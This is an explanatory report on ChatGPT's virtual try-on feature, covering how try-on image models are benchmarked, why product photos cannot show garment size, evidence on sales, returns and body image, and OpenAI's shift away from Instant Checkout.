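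Both scores average over the whole picture, so a small mistake hardly changes them. In a picture of 768 by 1,024 pixels, a logo of 40 by 30 pixels covers about 0.15% of the area, so the model could misspell the brand name and still get a very good score. *Beyond Global Realism* criticises these measures for overlooking such local errors. The test is also easier than a real try-on. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Tstars-Tryon 1.0* that it measures how well a model fills in a masked area, not how well it dresses someone in something new.

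When a shopper tries on something new, there is usually no real photo for comparison. Researchers then often use FID, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real photos. A neural network turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, and a program compares the averages and spread of those numbers in the two sets. If the list had only one number, the formula would be:

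FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two averages, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, which measure spread. Suppose the number describes how striped the clothes are, and both sets have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. FID is then 0, a perfect score. It would still be 0 if the model had put each shopper in a shirt meant for someone else, because the set would contain the same shirts. Liang, Qu and colleagues warn in *VTEdit-Bench* (2026) that FID can also mislead when a model copies the shopper's photo without changing the clothes.

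People can check whether the picture shows the right shirt. Researchers typically show them two generated pictures next to the original photos and ask which is better. The votes don't record how much better, so a slightly sharper button can count as much as a missing sleeve. Collecting votes is also slow, and three people made more than 15,000 judgements for Liang and colleagues. Voters who have never seen the shopper in the real shirt also can't know whether it would pull across the chest.

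To save labour, many researchers now use a vision-language model, which can interpret both pictures and text, to mark the results. Liang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to give marks out of 5 for preserving the person, copying the garment and producing a realistic picture. They used the lowest of the three marks as the overall score, so a realistic picture of the wrong coat gets a low score.

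GPT-4o ranked the pictures much as people did. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the human judges' rankings, compared with 0.75 between the judges themselves, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

AI graders are less dependable on individual details. For *Beyond Global Realism*, five experts marked seven features of the clothing, such as the neckline and logo, in about 1,600 try-on pictures. Researchers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba then tested whether AI graders could tell good results from poor ones. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 74%, Google's Gemini 3.1 scored 76%, and a smaller grader that Alibaba had trained for the job scored 77%. Using thousands of pictures largely cancels out a grader's random errors, but it doesn't correct for a fault that the grader consistently misses.

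### General editors against specialised models

The two most common sets of test pictures for try-on, VITON-HD and DressCode, mostly pair clean product shots with studio photos against plain backgrounds. *Oxygen-TryOn* describes them as tests of basic garment transfer. JD built a harder set of 1,000 cases from real-world pictures, half of them showing the item on another person. Two other benchmarks from 2026 include harder cases and compare general image editors with specialised try-on models.

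The larger one is VTEdit-Bench, which Liang and colleagues published in March. It has 24,220 test pairs and compares eight general editors with seven specialised models, using GPT-4o to mark a selection of the strongest.

On the ordinary task of putting a shop's garment on one person, the best general editor, Flux.2-klein, scored 3.96 out of 5, and the best specialised model, IDM-VTON, scored 3.60. The gap widened when the photo showed the person from the side or behind (3.99 against 2.73) and when it showed several people (3.56 against 1.65). However, IDM-VTON had the better FID on the ordinary task (7.40 against 11.92, where lower is better).

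The general editors did much worse when the garment came from a photo of someone else wearing it. Flux.2-klein's score for preserving the shopper fell from 4.61 to 1.55, and the score for Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit fell from 4.23 to 1.60. The software apparently sometimes confused the two people. CatVTON, a specialised model, did better, scoring 4.44. This matters for anyone who uploads a photo of a celebrity's outfit, and possibly for ordinary listings, since shops often photograph clothes on models. Liang and colleagues did not test an OpenAI image model, so ChatGPT may handle such photos better or worse.

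Chen and colleagues, who work for Alibaba, tested OpenAI's models on a benchmark of 1,780 cases. The cases cover clothes, shoes, bags and hats, with one to six items to try on at once. A vision-language model gave each result four marks out of 10, for the person, the garments, the background and physical plausibility. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four marks, which falls more than an ordinary average when one mark is low. For example, a picture with three 10s and a 2 gets 6.7 instead of 8.

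The table gives the results for a selection of models.

| Model | Type | One item, overall | One item, copying the garment | Several items, overall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tstars-Tryon 1.0 | Specialised | 9.37 | 8.83 | 9.17 |
| Seedream 5 lite | General | 9.30 | 8.64 | 8.91 |
| Nano Banana Pro | General | 9.23 | 8.60 | 8.54 |
| GPT Image 2 | General | 9.20 | 8.79 | 9.11 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | General | 8.89 | 8.56 | 8.39 |
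| FireRed-Image-Edit 1.1 | General | 8.86 | 7.80 | 4.82 |
| CatVTON | Specialised | 6.66 | 4.01 | not tested |
| FastFit | Specialised | 6.45 | 4.67 | 6.04 |

GPT Image 2 scored close to the top and copied single garments more faithfully than Google's Nano Banana Pro. It also handled complete outfits well, while FireRed's score fell sharply on them. In both tests, GPT Image 2 scored slightly higher for physical plausibility than the winning model.

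However, Alibaba designed the benchmark and built the winning model specifically for virtual try-on. People comparing the pictures also favoured Alibaba's model, preferring it to GPT Image 2 in 41.9% of cases, preferring GPT Image 2 in 15.5%, and calling the rest a tie. With five items, Alibaba's share rose to 50%. Across all comparisons, though, people judged GPT Image 2 at least as good 58% of the time.

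The averages also leave out cases in which OpenAI's models produced no picture, so a score of 9.2 out of 10 probably overstates how well they would serve shoppers. GPT Image 2 returned nothing for 107 cases with one item and 134 with several, which Chen and colleagues attribute to platform restrictions. If the single-item and multi-item cases make up the whole benchmark, the model failed on about 14% of them.

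Neither benchmark covers ChatGPT Images 2.5, which came out months later. Chen and colleagues ran its predecessor, GPT Image 2, at the "high" quality setting, which ChatGPT may not use. In comparisons of general image editing, voters preferred the newer model by a modest margin, so its try-ons are probably at least as good, though no published try-on benchmark appears to confirm this.

### Logos, patterns and accessories

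Small details are less accurate than a garment's overall shape. In *Beyond Global Realism*, Alibaba's grader marked 300 try-ons from a fast version of Qwen-Image-Edit on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 4.0 for the garment's outline and 3.7 for colour, but 3.1 for small details such as buttons and embroidery, and 2.2 for logos. A 2 for a logo means something is in roughly the right place but the brand is no longer recognisable. Further training raised the logo score to 2.8, still the lowest of the seven scores.

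These figures are for Qwen-Image-Edit, a different model, so they do not show how often ChatGPT garbles a logo. They do suggest that shoppers should check small details first. An image model can often draw a plausible row of buttons without copying the actual ones, so a shopper who likes a coat for its horn toggles should check the shop's own photos.

Colour mistakes are easier to overlook, because a picture with the wrong colour can look natural. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, which combined a fur coat with five other items, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro both gave the trousers the wrong colour. Alibaba chose this example to show off its own model, so the example proves that such errors happen but not that they are common.

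Accessories are not always harder than clothes. When Liang and colleagues had Flux.2-klein add several items at once, it scored 4.56 for shoes and 4.49 for bags, compared with 4.05 for trousers and skirts. Another general editor, DreamO, scored about 1 for shoes and bags. There is less evidence about smaller accessories. Feng and colleagues used 360 pairs in their test, an average of 30 for each type of item, which is enough to reveal large differences between models but too few to measure rare mistakes.

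### Errors across different bodies

An average score can hide poor results for a minority of people. Suppose a model scores 9.4 for 90% of the people in a test and 6.4 for the other 10%. Its average is 9.1, which looks excellent. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, about 75% of the people pictured are women and 85% are young. They do not report separate scores for different body types or skin tones in their main results.

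Ning, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *FitVTON* that public try-on datasets contain mostly tall, slim professional models. Software trained on these datasets often works less well for other people and defaults to an average fit. OpenAI describes its training data only in general terms, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT has the same problem.

Google's try-on tool had a related problem in 2025. When journalists at Fortune (2025) tried it, the tool made them look several pounds lighter. They also found that it did not account for body size, and Google's notice warned that fit and appearance would not be exact. This was an informal test of another company's software, more than a year before ChatGPT's try-on feature, but it illustrates an error that standard scores may miss, because a picture can look attractive and show the garment clearly even if it makes the shopper too slim.

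AI graders may have trouble with this error too. Chen and colleagues show their grader the garment when it scores how well the image model preserved the person, so that it won't mistake a bulky jacket for a change in body shape. That is sensible, but it could also lead the grader to accept a narrower waist as an effect of the clothes.

Early hands-on coverage of ChatGPT's feature, such as Oberoi's one-person test, does not establish how accurate the pictures are or whether they can show fit. Reviewers do not appear to have published a systematic test of the feature across different bodies, skin tones, patterns and accessories. A good test would compare ChatGPT's pictures with photos of a varied group of people wearing the real garments.

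### Why one product photo cannot show a size

Suppose a shopper's chest measures 100 cm, and a shirt measures 104 cm around the chest in medium and 112 cm in large. The medium would sit close to the body, with 4 cm to spare, and the large would hang loosely, with 12 cm.

The shop uses the same product photo for both sizes. If the model receives only that photo, the shopper's selfie and a standard instruction, it makes the picture from these inputs:

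picture = f(photo of the shopper, photo of the shirt, instruction, random variation)

Every input is the same for the medium and the large. Two pictures may differ because image models involve some randomness, but the difference has nothing to do with the shirt's size, so generating more pictures won't help the shopper choose which size to order.

A better photo of the shopper does not solve this. A face-only selfie doesn't show whether the shopper's chest measures 90 cm or 110 cm. A full-body photo shows the shopper's proportions but not their scale. Someone 170 cm tall with a 100 cm chest can look the same in a photo as someone 187 cm tall with a 110 cm chest, if all the second person's measurements are 10% larger. The medium shirt would leave the first person 4 cm to spare but be 6 cm too small for the second. An object of known size in the background could provide the scale if the software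 used it.

The same limit applies to many accessories. A selfie and a product photo cannot show whether sunglasses are wide enough for the shopper's head unless the software also has the actual widths of the sunglasses and the head.

The unpublished instruction behind the Try on button might include size information from the listing, but that would help only if the model could use it. When Ning and colleagues gave Nano Banana written descriptions of garment and body sizes, it still produced much the same "neutral fit" on different people.

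*FIT* (Karras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current try-on methods tend to show a good fit regardless of the sizes involved, and attributes this to a lack of training pictures of clothes that are much too big or too small. The pictures can therefore mislead shoppers about size. The 187 cm shopper, who could not comfortably close the medium shirt, might see a picture in which it fits perfectly.

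### Research that adds measurements

Several research groups have tried to give the software the missing information. Yamashita, Nakatani and Ukita (2024), in *Size-Variable Virtual Try-On with Physical Clothes Size*, filmed 26 people wearing different sizes of the same clothes. A program then picked out 3,746 pairs of frames in which a person held almost the same pose. The pairs cover 14 types of clothes, each with five measurements: back length, sleeve length, shoulder width, body width and neck size.

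Their network receives the measurements of both the garment in the person's photo and the new one, and uses the difference to predict how the garment's outline should change. It doesn't need the person's body measurements because the old garment provides the scale. If the shopper's photo showed them in the 104 cm shirt, the network could estimate how much wider the 112 cm shirt should look. But the shopper has to know the measurements of what they are wearing.

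To score the results, Yamashita and colleagues compared the predicted area of the garment's body and sleeves with the area in a real photo. They combined the two errors in this formula, where T is the error for the body of the garment and S is the error for the sleeves:

size error = 2TS / (T + S)

The new method had an error of 0.42% of the picture's area, compared with 0.73% for keeping the old garment's outline and 1.03% for an ordinary warping method. The usual measures of picture quality did not reflect this improvement in size. Keeping the old outline had a slightly better FID than the new method (15.77 against 16.25), and the two had the same LPIPS score.

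A method can do well on the size score by getting only one part right, because the score is a harmonic mean of the errors and stays close to the smaller one. If the error is 0.1% for the body and 1.9% for the sleeves, the score is 0.19%, although the ordinary average is 1%.

Other systems give the user a simpler choice. *SiCo* (Chen, Lim and colleagues, 2024) asks users for their usual sizes in tops and bottoms, then shows how different sizes of an item would look in their photo. *Diffusion Model-Based Size Variable Virtual Try-On Technology and Evaluation Method* (2025) describes a system that makes a separate mask for each garment size. *FitControler* (2025) uses 5,000 pairs of pictures of men's shirts, labelled slim, regular or loose, and 8,000 of men's trousers, labelled tapered or straight. These labels describe a garment's cut, and a loose-cut shirt can still be too small for a particular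 person.

Filming people in every size is slow, so newer projects simulate the clothes instead. Karras and colleagues, from the University of Washington and Google Research, created more than 1.13 million sets of pictures with exact body and garment measurements. They generated three-dimensional garments, used a physics simulation to drape them over bodies, and made the results look like photographs. They deliberately included bad fits, which fashion photographs rarely show.

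Ning and colleagues used a similar method for FitVTON. Their program starts with a medium garment on an average body, then gradually changes the body to one of 16 shapes and moves it into a new pose while a simulation calculates how the cloth stretches and folds. This produced 78,080 training examples from only 19 garments. Because simulated cloth looks artificial, they trained the model further on pictures derived from real fashion photos, without changing the part that had learned to interpret size descriptions.

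The researchers also ran a test that most benchmarks lack, comparing generated pictures with real photos of five men and five women posing in 14 garments. GPT-5.2 scored the fit from 1 to 5, based on where the garment sat on the body, how tight it was, its outline, and faults such as unnatural pulling. FitVTON averaged 3.08, Nano Banana 2.82 and CatVTON 2.30. When 20 people chose the picture that best matched the real fit, they picked FitVTON's 33% of the time and Nano Banana's 26%. Random guessing among the six models would have given each about 17%.

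These results are less impressive for the shirt example, because FitVTON and Nano Banana scored almost the same for tightness on tops (2.94 and 2.91). Most of FitVTON's lead came from trousers and skirts. All 14 garments were size medium, so the test measured how one size looks on different bodies, but not whether the model can show the difference between a medium and a large. Each rival ran with its own default instruction, so it may not have received the size information that FitVTON did.

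FitVTON also works with broad descriptions such as "medium-size" and "plus-sized" rather than centimetres. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot represent exact body measurements or the exact amount of spare room in a garment. It might show a shopper that a shirt will be generally loose, but it could not reliably show the difference between 4 cm and 6 cm of spare room, which can determine whether a stiff cotton shirt is comfortable.

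### Can brands supply what is missing?

In *ChatGPT try-ons*, a comment article in the trade publication Just Style (Abdulla, 2026), Jacquelyn Baker argues that ChatGPT can become the new fitting room only if brands can tell it what fits. Baker is Global General Manager, Consumer at APPLY, and may gain business if brands spend more on their product data.

Better size data would solve part of the problem. Size labels are of little use, because one brand's medium may be another's large. ChatGPT would need the finished garment's measurements in every size, and merchants can already send product information directly to OpenAI. Those measurements could show, for example, that a shirt measures 104 cm in medium and 112 cm in large.

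But brands can't supply the shopper's chest measurement, so the shopper would have to enter it, or the software would have to estimate it from a photo with a reliable scale. The image model would also need training on clothes that fit badly, or it might keep drawing both sizes as a good fit.

ChatGPT could give written advice about fit much more easily than it could produce an accurate picture. Given the three measurements, it could subtract 100 from 104 and 112, tell the shopper that the medium leaves 4 cm of room and the large leaves 12 cm, and ask whether they prefer a close or loose fit. Shoppers can already do the same with a tape measure and the merchant's size chart, and use the try-on picture to decide whether they like the colour.

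## Does virtual try-on change what people buy, what they return and how they see their bodies?

Neither OpenAI nor outside researchers appear to have published results on how try-on in ChatGPT affects purchases, returns or body image. Launch reports, such as *ChatGPT can now help you virtually try on clothes* by Campbell (2026) for the technology site Engadget, describe the feature but do not measure its effects.

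The best evidence comes from older tools called virtual fitting rooms. In most of these, shoppers enter their body measurements and see the garment on an avatar with a similar build. ChatGPT uses a photo of the shopper instead, so its pictures look more like the shopper but cannot show which size would fit. Findings about virtual fitting rooms may therefore not apply to ChatGPT.

### Field experiments on sales and returns

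Gallino and Moreno ran the most informative experiments, described in *The Value of Fit Information in Online Retail* (2018). They worked with a large Latin American retailer to test Metail's virtual fitting room for women's clothing. Shoppers entered their measurements to create an avatar and could then change its hair and skin tone, according to *The Value of Certainty*, an article from Gallino's employer, the Tuck School of Business.

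When a shopper first clicked on a garment the tool could display, a program randomly assigned them to a group with or without the tool. Both groups should therefore have had about the same share of keen shoppers.

In the second of two studies, shoppers who had the tool bought 22% more products than those who didn't (385,384 versus 315,050). For garments the tool could display, they bought 17% more (14,142 versus 12,095). The difference ranged from 11% for dresses to 38% for knitwear, although the two groups together bought only 429 pieces of knitwear.

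Those garments made up less than 4% of everything sold, so about 97% of the extra products could not be tried on virtually. Gallino and Moreno argue that the tool also helped sell other products, partly by making customers more loyal. That is possible, but one would expect the largest gain among the garments that shoppers could try on. The figures are also total units, not purchases per shopper, so they measure the tool's effect only if the two groups were about the same size.

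In *View from Academia*, a column on returns research, Ferguson, Shang and Galbreth (2018) report that the tool also made returns about 5% less likely in one study. In a second study, it reduced by at least 25% the practice of "home try-on", in which customers order several sizes of an item and send back the ones that don't fit.

ChatGPT's pictures are unlikely to reduce home try-on the way Metail's tool did, because they don't help shoppers choose a size. Metail's tool used the shopper's measurements, and Gallino and Moreno attribute part of its effect to the sizes it recommended.

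In *Want Customers to 'TRY IT ON'?*, Xiong summarises another set of field experiments, which she ran with Shuai Yang at two online clothing retailers to test whether the avatar has to resemble the shopper. Introducing a virtual fitting room increased sales at both retailers. Personalised avatars increased sales more than generic ones, made customers more satisfied and reduced returns.

However, personalised avatars lost their sales advantage when shoppers could also see the usual promotional photos. Such photos show the garment on an attractive model, who looks more impressive in it than most people do. Xiong therefore advises shops to replace promotional photos with personalised avatars. ChatGPT's listings have a product picture as well as the Try on button, so they resemble the arrangement in which avatars lost their advantage.

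### Studies of AI-generated try-on

Research on newer AI tools has mostly measured opinions and use. Chen and colleagues had 48 people try versions of SiCo, the system with adjustable garment sizes, that showed clothes on either their own photo or a model's. Participants strongly preferred being able to adjust the size, which ChatGPT's feature does not offer. *The AI Revolution in Virtual Try-Ons*, a 2026 survey of 509 US shoppers, covers how users rate AI try-on and whether they expect to stay loyal to a shop. Neither study shows what people later bought or returned.

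Alibaba's try-on model in the Taobao shopping app has served several million people and handled tens of millions of requests, Chen and colleagues report in their paper on Tstars-Tryon. That is good evidence of demand for try-on, but people may use it for fun without buying anything.

*How Fit-Revealing Interfaces Reshape Online Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how sales change when shoppers can use generated try-on pictures or augmented reality, which places a virtual object in a live view of a room. Its central point is that seeing a product in their own setting can put people off as well as persuade them.

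Suppose 100 shoppers are considering a popular coat, and 80 would buy it without trying it on. After using virtual try-on, a quarter of those 80 decide the coat doesn't suit them, and a quarter of the other 20 decide it does. The shop loses 20 sales and gains 5. For a less popular coat that only 20 would have bought, the same proportions give 5 lost sales and 20 new ones. These numbers are hypothetical, but the model also predicts that try-on should help products with weaker reviews and can reduce sales of highly rated ones. Some of the coats in those lost sales would have been returned, so the losses are not entirely bad for the shop.

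The paper estimates an average sales increase of 3.94%, using a simulation based on weekly sales in five product categories, including cabinets and air conditioners, at a retailer with an augmented reality tool. The size of the effect is plausible, but the estimate does not measure what happens when people see clothes on themselves.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with a chat assistant that answered questions from people watching livestreamed sales. The assistant generated no try-on pictures, but it increased sales by 3% and reduced the return rate by about 12.6%. If ChatGPT reduces returns, its answers about cloth and sizing could contribute more than its pictures.

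### What companies claim

Companies report much larger effects. The chipmaker NVIDIA promotes results from Doris.ai, which makes virtual fitting rooms. At Nike's distributor in Brazil, the share of in-store users who bought something reportedly rose from 8% to 20%. At an unnamed retailer, returns reportedly fell by 66% and the share of online visitors who bought something rose from 4.6% to 10.6%.

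These claims are not based on a comparison with a randomly chosen group of shoppers who did not have the tool, so a sale, a new collection or a change in the kind of customer could account for some of the difference.

DRESSX, which sells AI try-on, analysed data from more than a million shoppers on luxury fashion sites for its *AI Virtual Try-On Report 2026* (2026). It found that shoppers who used try-on added more items to their baskets and were more likely to buy, but those shoppers chose to use it and may already have been keener to buy. Suppose a shop has 100 visitors who are keen to buy and 900 who are just looking, and 20 of the keen visitors and 18 of the others buy something. If only the keen visitors use try-on, 20% of its users will buy, compared with 2% of everyone else, even if the tool has no effect.

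The German retailer Breuninger also says that AI try-on increased its sales. *Fitting the future* (Menzel and Rascher, 2026) gives the company's account, but Rascher works for Breuninger and Menzel works for Google Cloud, which helped build the tool. Other figures are only what companies hope to achieve. Levi Strauss, for example, is developing a try-on feature "with the aim of" selling more and reducing returns, according to EMARKETER's *Retailers rely on virtual try-on to curb returns, boost conversions*.

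Some claims about returns concern sizing tools rather than virtual try-on. In a Fortune report (2025), a sizing company said that returns had fallen dramatically at one of its clients, the womenswear label Maje. The same report describes a tool from the retailer Zalando that uses two photos of the customer in tight-fitting clothes to help them avoid returns. Good results from such tools wouldn't show whether a picture of the customer in a new coat would also reduce returns.

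### Why sales and returns can rise together

US shoppers returned 15.8% of all retail sales in 2025, worth $849.9 billion, and 19.3% of online sales. These figures cover all kinds of goods and come from the National Retail Federation, a trade body, as cited in PYMNTS's *Retailers Bet on AI Fitting Rooms to Slash Costly Returns*. There does not seem to be an equally recent official or trade-body rate for clothing alone. Gallino told the Tuck School of Business that many online retailers face return rates of 40% or 50%, but that remark was about research published in 2018.

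There is also no reliable figure for the share of clothing returns caused by size or fit. *Do Fit Opinions Matter?*, an academic study of product reviews, describes uncertainty about fit as one of the main reasons people give for high online return rates, and no available evidence is more precise. The share matters because ChatGPT's pictures are more likely to prevent returns over colour or style than returns over size.

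Virtual try-on can increase a shop's total returns even if it helps people choose better, because it can also increase orders. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 orders and customers return 25% of them, or 250. If try-on increases orders by 5% and the return rate stays the same, the shop will have 1,050 orders and about 263 returns, 13 more than before.

The table extends this hypothetical example. The last three rows use the effect sizes from Gallino and Moreno's studies. Ferguson and colleagues do not say whether the 5% fall in the probability of a return is relative (from 25% to 23.75%) or in percentage points (from 25% to 20%), so the table includes both.

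| Hypothetical case | Orders | Return rate | Returns | Orders kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before try-on | 1,000 | 25% | 250 | 750 |
| 5% more orders, same return rate | 1,050 | 25% | 263 | 787 |
| 5% more orders, rate 5% lower | 1,050 | 23.75% | 249 | 801 |
| 22% more orders, rate 5% lower | 1,220 | 23.75% | 290 | 930 |
| 22% more orders, rate 5 points lower | 1,220 | 20% | 244 | 976 |

In the fourth case, returns rise by 40 even though the tool works as intended. The shop gains only if the profit from 180 more completed sales exceeds the cost of the extra returns. A company that reports only a lower return rate, or only higher sales, leaves out half of this calculation.

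The people who place the extra orders may also differ from the shop's usual customers. If try-on mainly persuades hesitant shoppers, they might return more than 25% of what they buy. If they returned 40% of the 50 extra orders in the second case, total returns would be 270.

### Seeing one's own body

The strongest evidence that virtual try-on can affect how people feel about their bodies also comes from research on avatars. *Virtual Fitting Room Effect* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) combined sales data with five laboratory experiments. The sales data covered more than 8,000 customers of an online women's clothing shop in China, according to Iowa State University's *Virtual fitting rooms can be a double-edged sword* (2023). Customers could create an avatar by uploading their measurements and a photo of their face. The researchers compared purchases in the four weeks before and after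 the virtual fitting room launched.

Purchases rose among customers with a low body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and fell among those with a high BMI. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment because a discount or a change of season could also affect sales. But either would have to affect slimmer and heavier customers in opposite ways to explain this result.

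The laboratory experiments suggest why it happened. Heavier participants felt that an avatar resembling their own body threatened their self-image, and they tended to blame the clothes. In one follow-up study, the virtual fitting room also lowered their self-esteem. Huifang Mao, one of the researchers, told Iowa State University that the effect may be stronger than in a physical fitting room because the avatar stands against a white background with nothing else to look at.

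Yang and colleagues identified four ways to reduce the harm:

- showing models of different sizes, shapes and ages
- giving the avatar a mannequin's face
- letting customers contribute to charity with their purchase
- using the fitting room for high-status products

The mannequin's face is the detail that differs most from ChatGPT's feature, which is meant to show a recognisable picture of the user. But a try-on picture normally keeps the background of the user's own photo, which may make it less stark than an avatar on white. Without a direct test, it is hard to say whether ChatGPT's pictures would have a larger or smaller effect.

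People who are unhappy with their bodies may also avoid these tools. In *How Body Esteem Influences Virtual Model Selection*, Wu and Jin (2025) found that shoppers in China with higher body esteem were more willing to choose a virtual model of their own size and more likely to intend to use a fitting room. Those with lower body esteem tended to choose a model larger than themselves. A survey of only people who already use try-on could therefore make it look better for body image than it would be for shoppers in general.

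### Experiments with other pictures

BMI doesn't measure body dissatisfaction, since people of any size can like or dislike their bodies. *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes* comes closer to testing whether prior dissatisfaction matters. It reports two randomised experiments in which women spent 15 minutes on a memory task using photographs of other women. One group saw women of normal weight, another saw the same women altered to look underweight, and a third saw them altered to look overweight.

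The first experiment involved 90 women aged 18 to 25 with a normal BMI, and the second involved 96 women who were already very dissatisfied with their bodies. In both, women who had seen normal or overweight bodies were afterwards more satisfied with their own size than women who had seen underweight ones. Because the two groups were tested in separate experiments, the results do not establish which group was more sensitive to the bodies they saw.

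This result is relevant to try-on because the researchers changed only the size of the bodies, which an image model might also do by accident. It suggests that regularly seeing slimmed bodies could shift what people consider normal. However, the participants saw other people, and seeing an altered image of oneself could have a different effect.

Telling people that a picture is artificial may not protect their body image. For *Filtering Trust* (2026), researchers showed 296 women ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female influencers and told only half the women how AI had been involved. Body satisfaction fell in both groups, and being told about the AI made no significant difference. All the participants saw AI-generated pictures, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary photos of influencers would have had the same effect.

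There is less evidence about AI pictures of oneself, and most of it is correlational. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* compares 302 children in Mexico by their exposure to generative AI. Average body satisfaction was 3.0 with low exposure, 2.7 with medium and 2.1 with high. Exposure accounted for about 9% of the variation in satisfaction. The pictures may have made some children less satisfied, but children who already disliked how they looked may also have used the software more.

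The review *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* describes two surveys by Garg and colleagues with 780 users of AI beauty filters, which smooth skin and reshape faces. People used the filters more when the result matched the person they wanted to be. It would be a problem if try-on images attracted shoppers for the same reason, because shoppers need to know how a coat looks on the body they have.

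### Possible benefits and harms

Virtual try-on could also be good for body image. Most clothing photos show slim professional models, and a shopper who can see a coat on their own body has less reason to compare themselves with a model. *Which Body Would You Like to Have?* reports that women found their real bodies more attractive when virtual reality showed them as another person would see them. It also reports that people's mental pictures of their bodies were very inaccurate. An accurate try-on picture might help correct them, though a still photo is very different from virtual reality.

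A ChatGPT picture may also make shoppers more confident about fit, though that confidence would be misplaced. According to *Perceived match between own and observed models' bodies*, earlier research found that people were more confident about fit and more inclined to buy when the model in a virtual try-on resembled them.

The main risk is that the picture flatters the shopper, as Google's did when Fortune's journalists tried its tool. Kao and Jai propose in *Mirror, Mirror on Your Palm* that generated try-ons may influence purchases through how well the picture matches both a shopper's actual self and their ideal self, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this in an experiment. If they are right about the ideal self, a picture that takes a few centimetres off the shopper's waist could help to sell a coat, so the shop may have little immediate reason to object. When the coat arrived,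 the shopper would see the difference in a mirror and might blame the coat, their body or both.

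## Why did OpenAI add try-on to ChatGPT, and what do its rivals offer?

OpenAI does not appear to have given a business reason for adding try-on to ChatGPT. The most likely reason is that it wants people to choose products there, even if they buy them elsewhere. In March 2026, about six months before the Try on button appeared, the company gave up on selling products directly from ChatGPT's listings and said it would focus on helping people decide what to buy. For clothes, much of that decision depends on how the item looks on the shopper.

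### From product listings to Instant Checkout

ChatGPT began showing product listings in April 2025. A request such as "best 4K monitor under $500" brought up pictures, star ratings, prices and review summaries, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gains New Shopping Features With Visual Search and More*. People could use the listings without an account, and they followed a link to the retailer's website to buy a product. OpenAI said that advertising and affiliate deals did not influence the results. In an affiliate deal, a website earns a commission for sending customers to a shop.

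On 29 September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy products without leaving the conversation. It started with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy, and more than a million merchants using Shopify, which provides software for online shops, were supposed to follow "soon". Fortune (2025) called the service a big step towards earning money from ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, many of whom paid nothing.

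Shoppers confirmed their delivery details and paid in ChatGPT, and the merchant handled delivery, returns and customer support. To make this work, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a set of technical rules that ChatGPT and a merchant's computers follow. They made it open source so other companies could use it.

Shopping research followed on 24 November 2025. This slower tool, meant for harder choices, asks about the shopper's budget and preferences, reads retail websites and writes a buyer's guide in a few minutes. While it works, the shopper can mark products "Not interested" or "More like this". OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) says the tool performs especially well in "detail-heavy categories" such as electronics, beauty and kitchen appliances.

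Clothing is not on that list, although one of OpenAI's sample requests is for a full-length version of a particular dress. Shoppers can use a written comparison to find a quieter vacuum cleaner, but not to see whether a green dress suits them. OpenAI later added try-on to help with this.

### Why Instant Checkout fell short

In early March 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI was scaling back Instant Checkout. A spokesperson then told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the service was "moving to Apps", programs that merchants build to run inside ChatGPT. On 24 March, OpenAI wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version had not been flexible enough and that merchants would use their own checkouts.

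Merchants said more bluntly that few people bought anything. An Etsy spokesperson told Modern Retail that the company had made millions of items available but did not see a large volume of sales (*What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout*, 2026).

From November 2025, Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, according to Search Engine Land. Walmart reported that the purchase rate in ChatGPT was a third of the rate among shoppers who clicked through to its website. The two groups may not have been looking at the same products, though, so some of the difference could come from which products Walmart sold in each place.

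Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive who disclosed the figure, attributed it to Instant Checkout handling only one item at a time. He said customers feared receiving five boxes instead of one, and didn't want to buy one item in ChatGPT when they already had others in their Walmart basket. The limit would be especially inconvenient for clothes, since someone buying a jumper, trousers and a belt would have to pay three times. TechInformed reports that OpenAI had planned to add multi-item baskets.

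Instant Checkout also had too few merchants. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told investors on 3 March that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. But a shortage of products can't be the whole explanation, because Etsy and Walmart offered plenty and still sold little.

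Selling also turned out to be complicated. OpenAI had not yet set up a way to collect and pay state sales taxes, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans*. Value Added Resource's *OpenAI Hits Pause on “Buy in ChatGPT”*, which also relies on The Information's reporting, describes further problems with detecting fraud and tracking stock. An executive at a large retailer had told Modern Retail in October 2025 that the service would also need coupons, loyalty schemes and in-store pickup, none of which it ever got.

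The same reports say people did use ChatGPT to compare products and get links to shops. In March 2026, the research firm Forrester surveyed people in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly use AI tools to answer questions. Researching a product or service was one of their two most common uses, and completing a purchase was the least common, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. OpenAI therefore had good reason to improve the part of shopping that people already did in ChatGPT.

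### What replaced it

The March update let shoppers browse products as a grid of pictures, compare them side by side and upload a photo to find similar items. OpenAI offered it on the free plan and on its Go, Plus and Pro subscriptions. On the same day, Walmart introduced an app in ChatGPT that let customers link their Walmart accounts, use their loyalty benefits and pay through Walmart. Forrester notes that apps can technically take payments, but most merchants that have one appear to send customers to their own websites.

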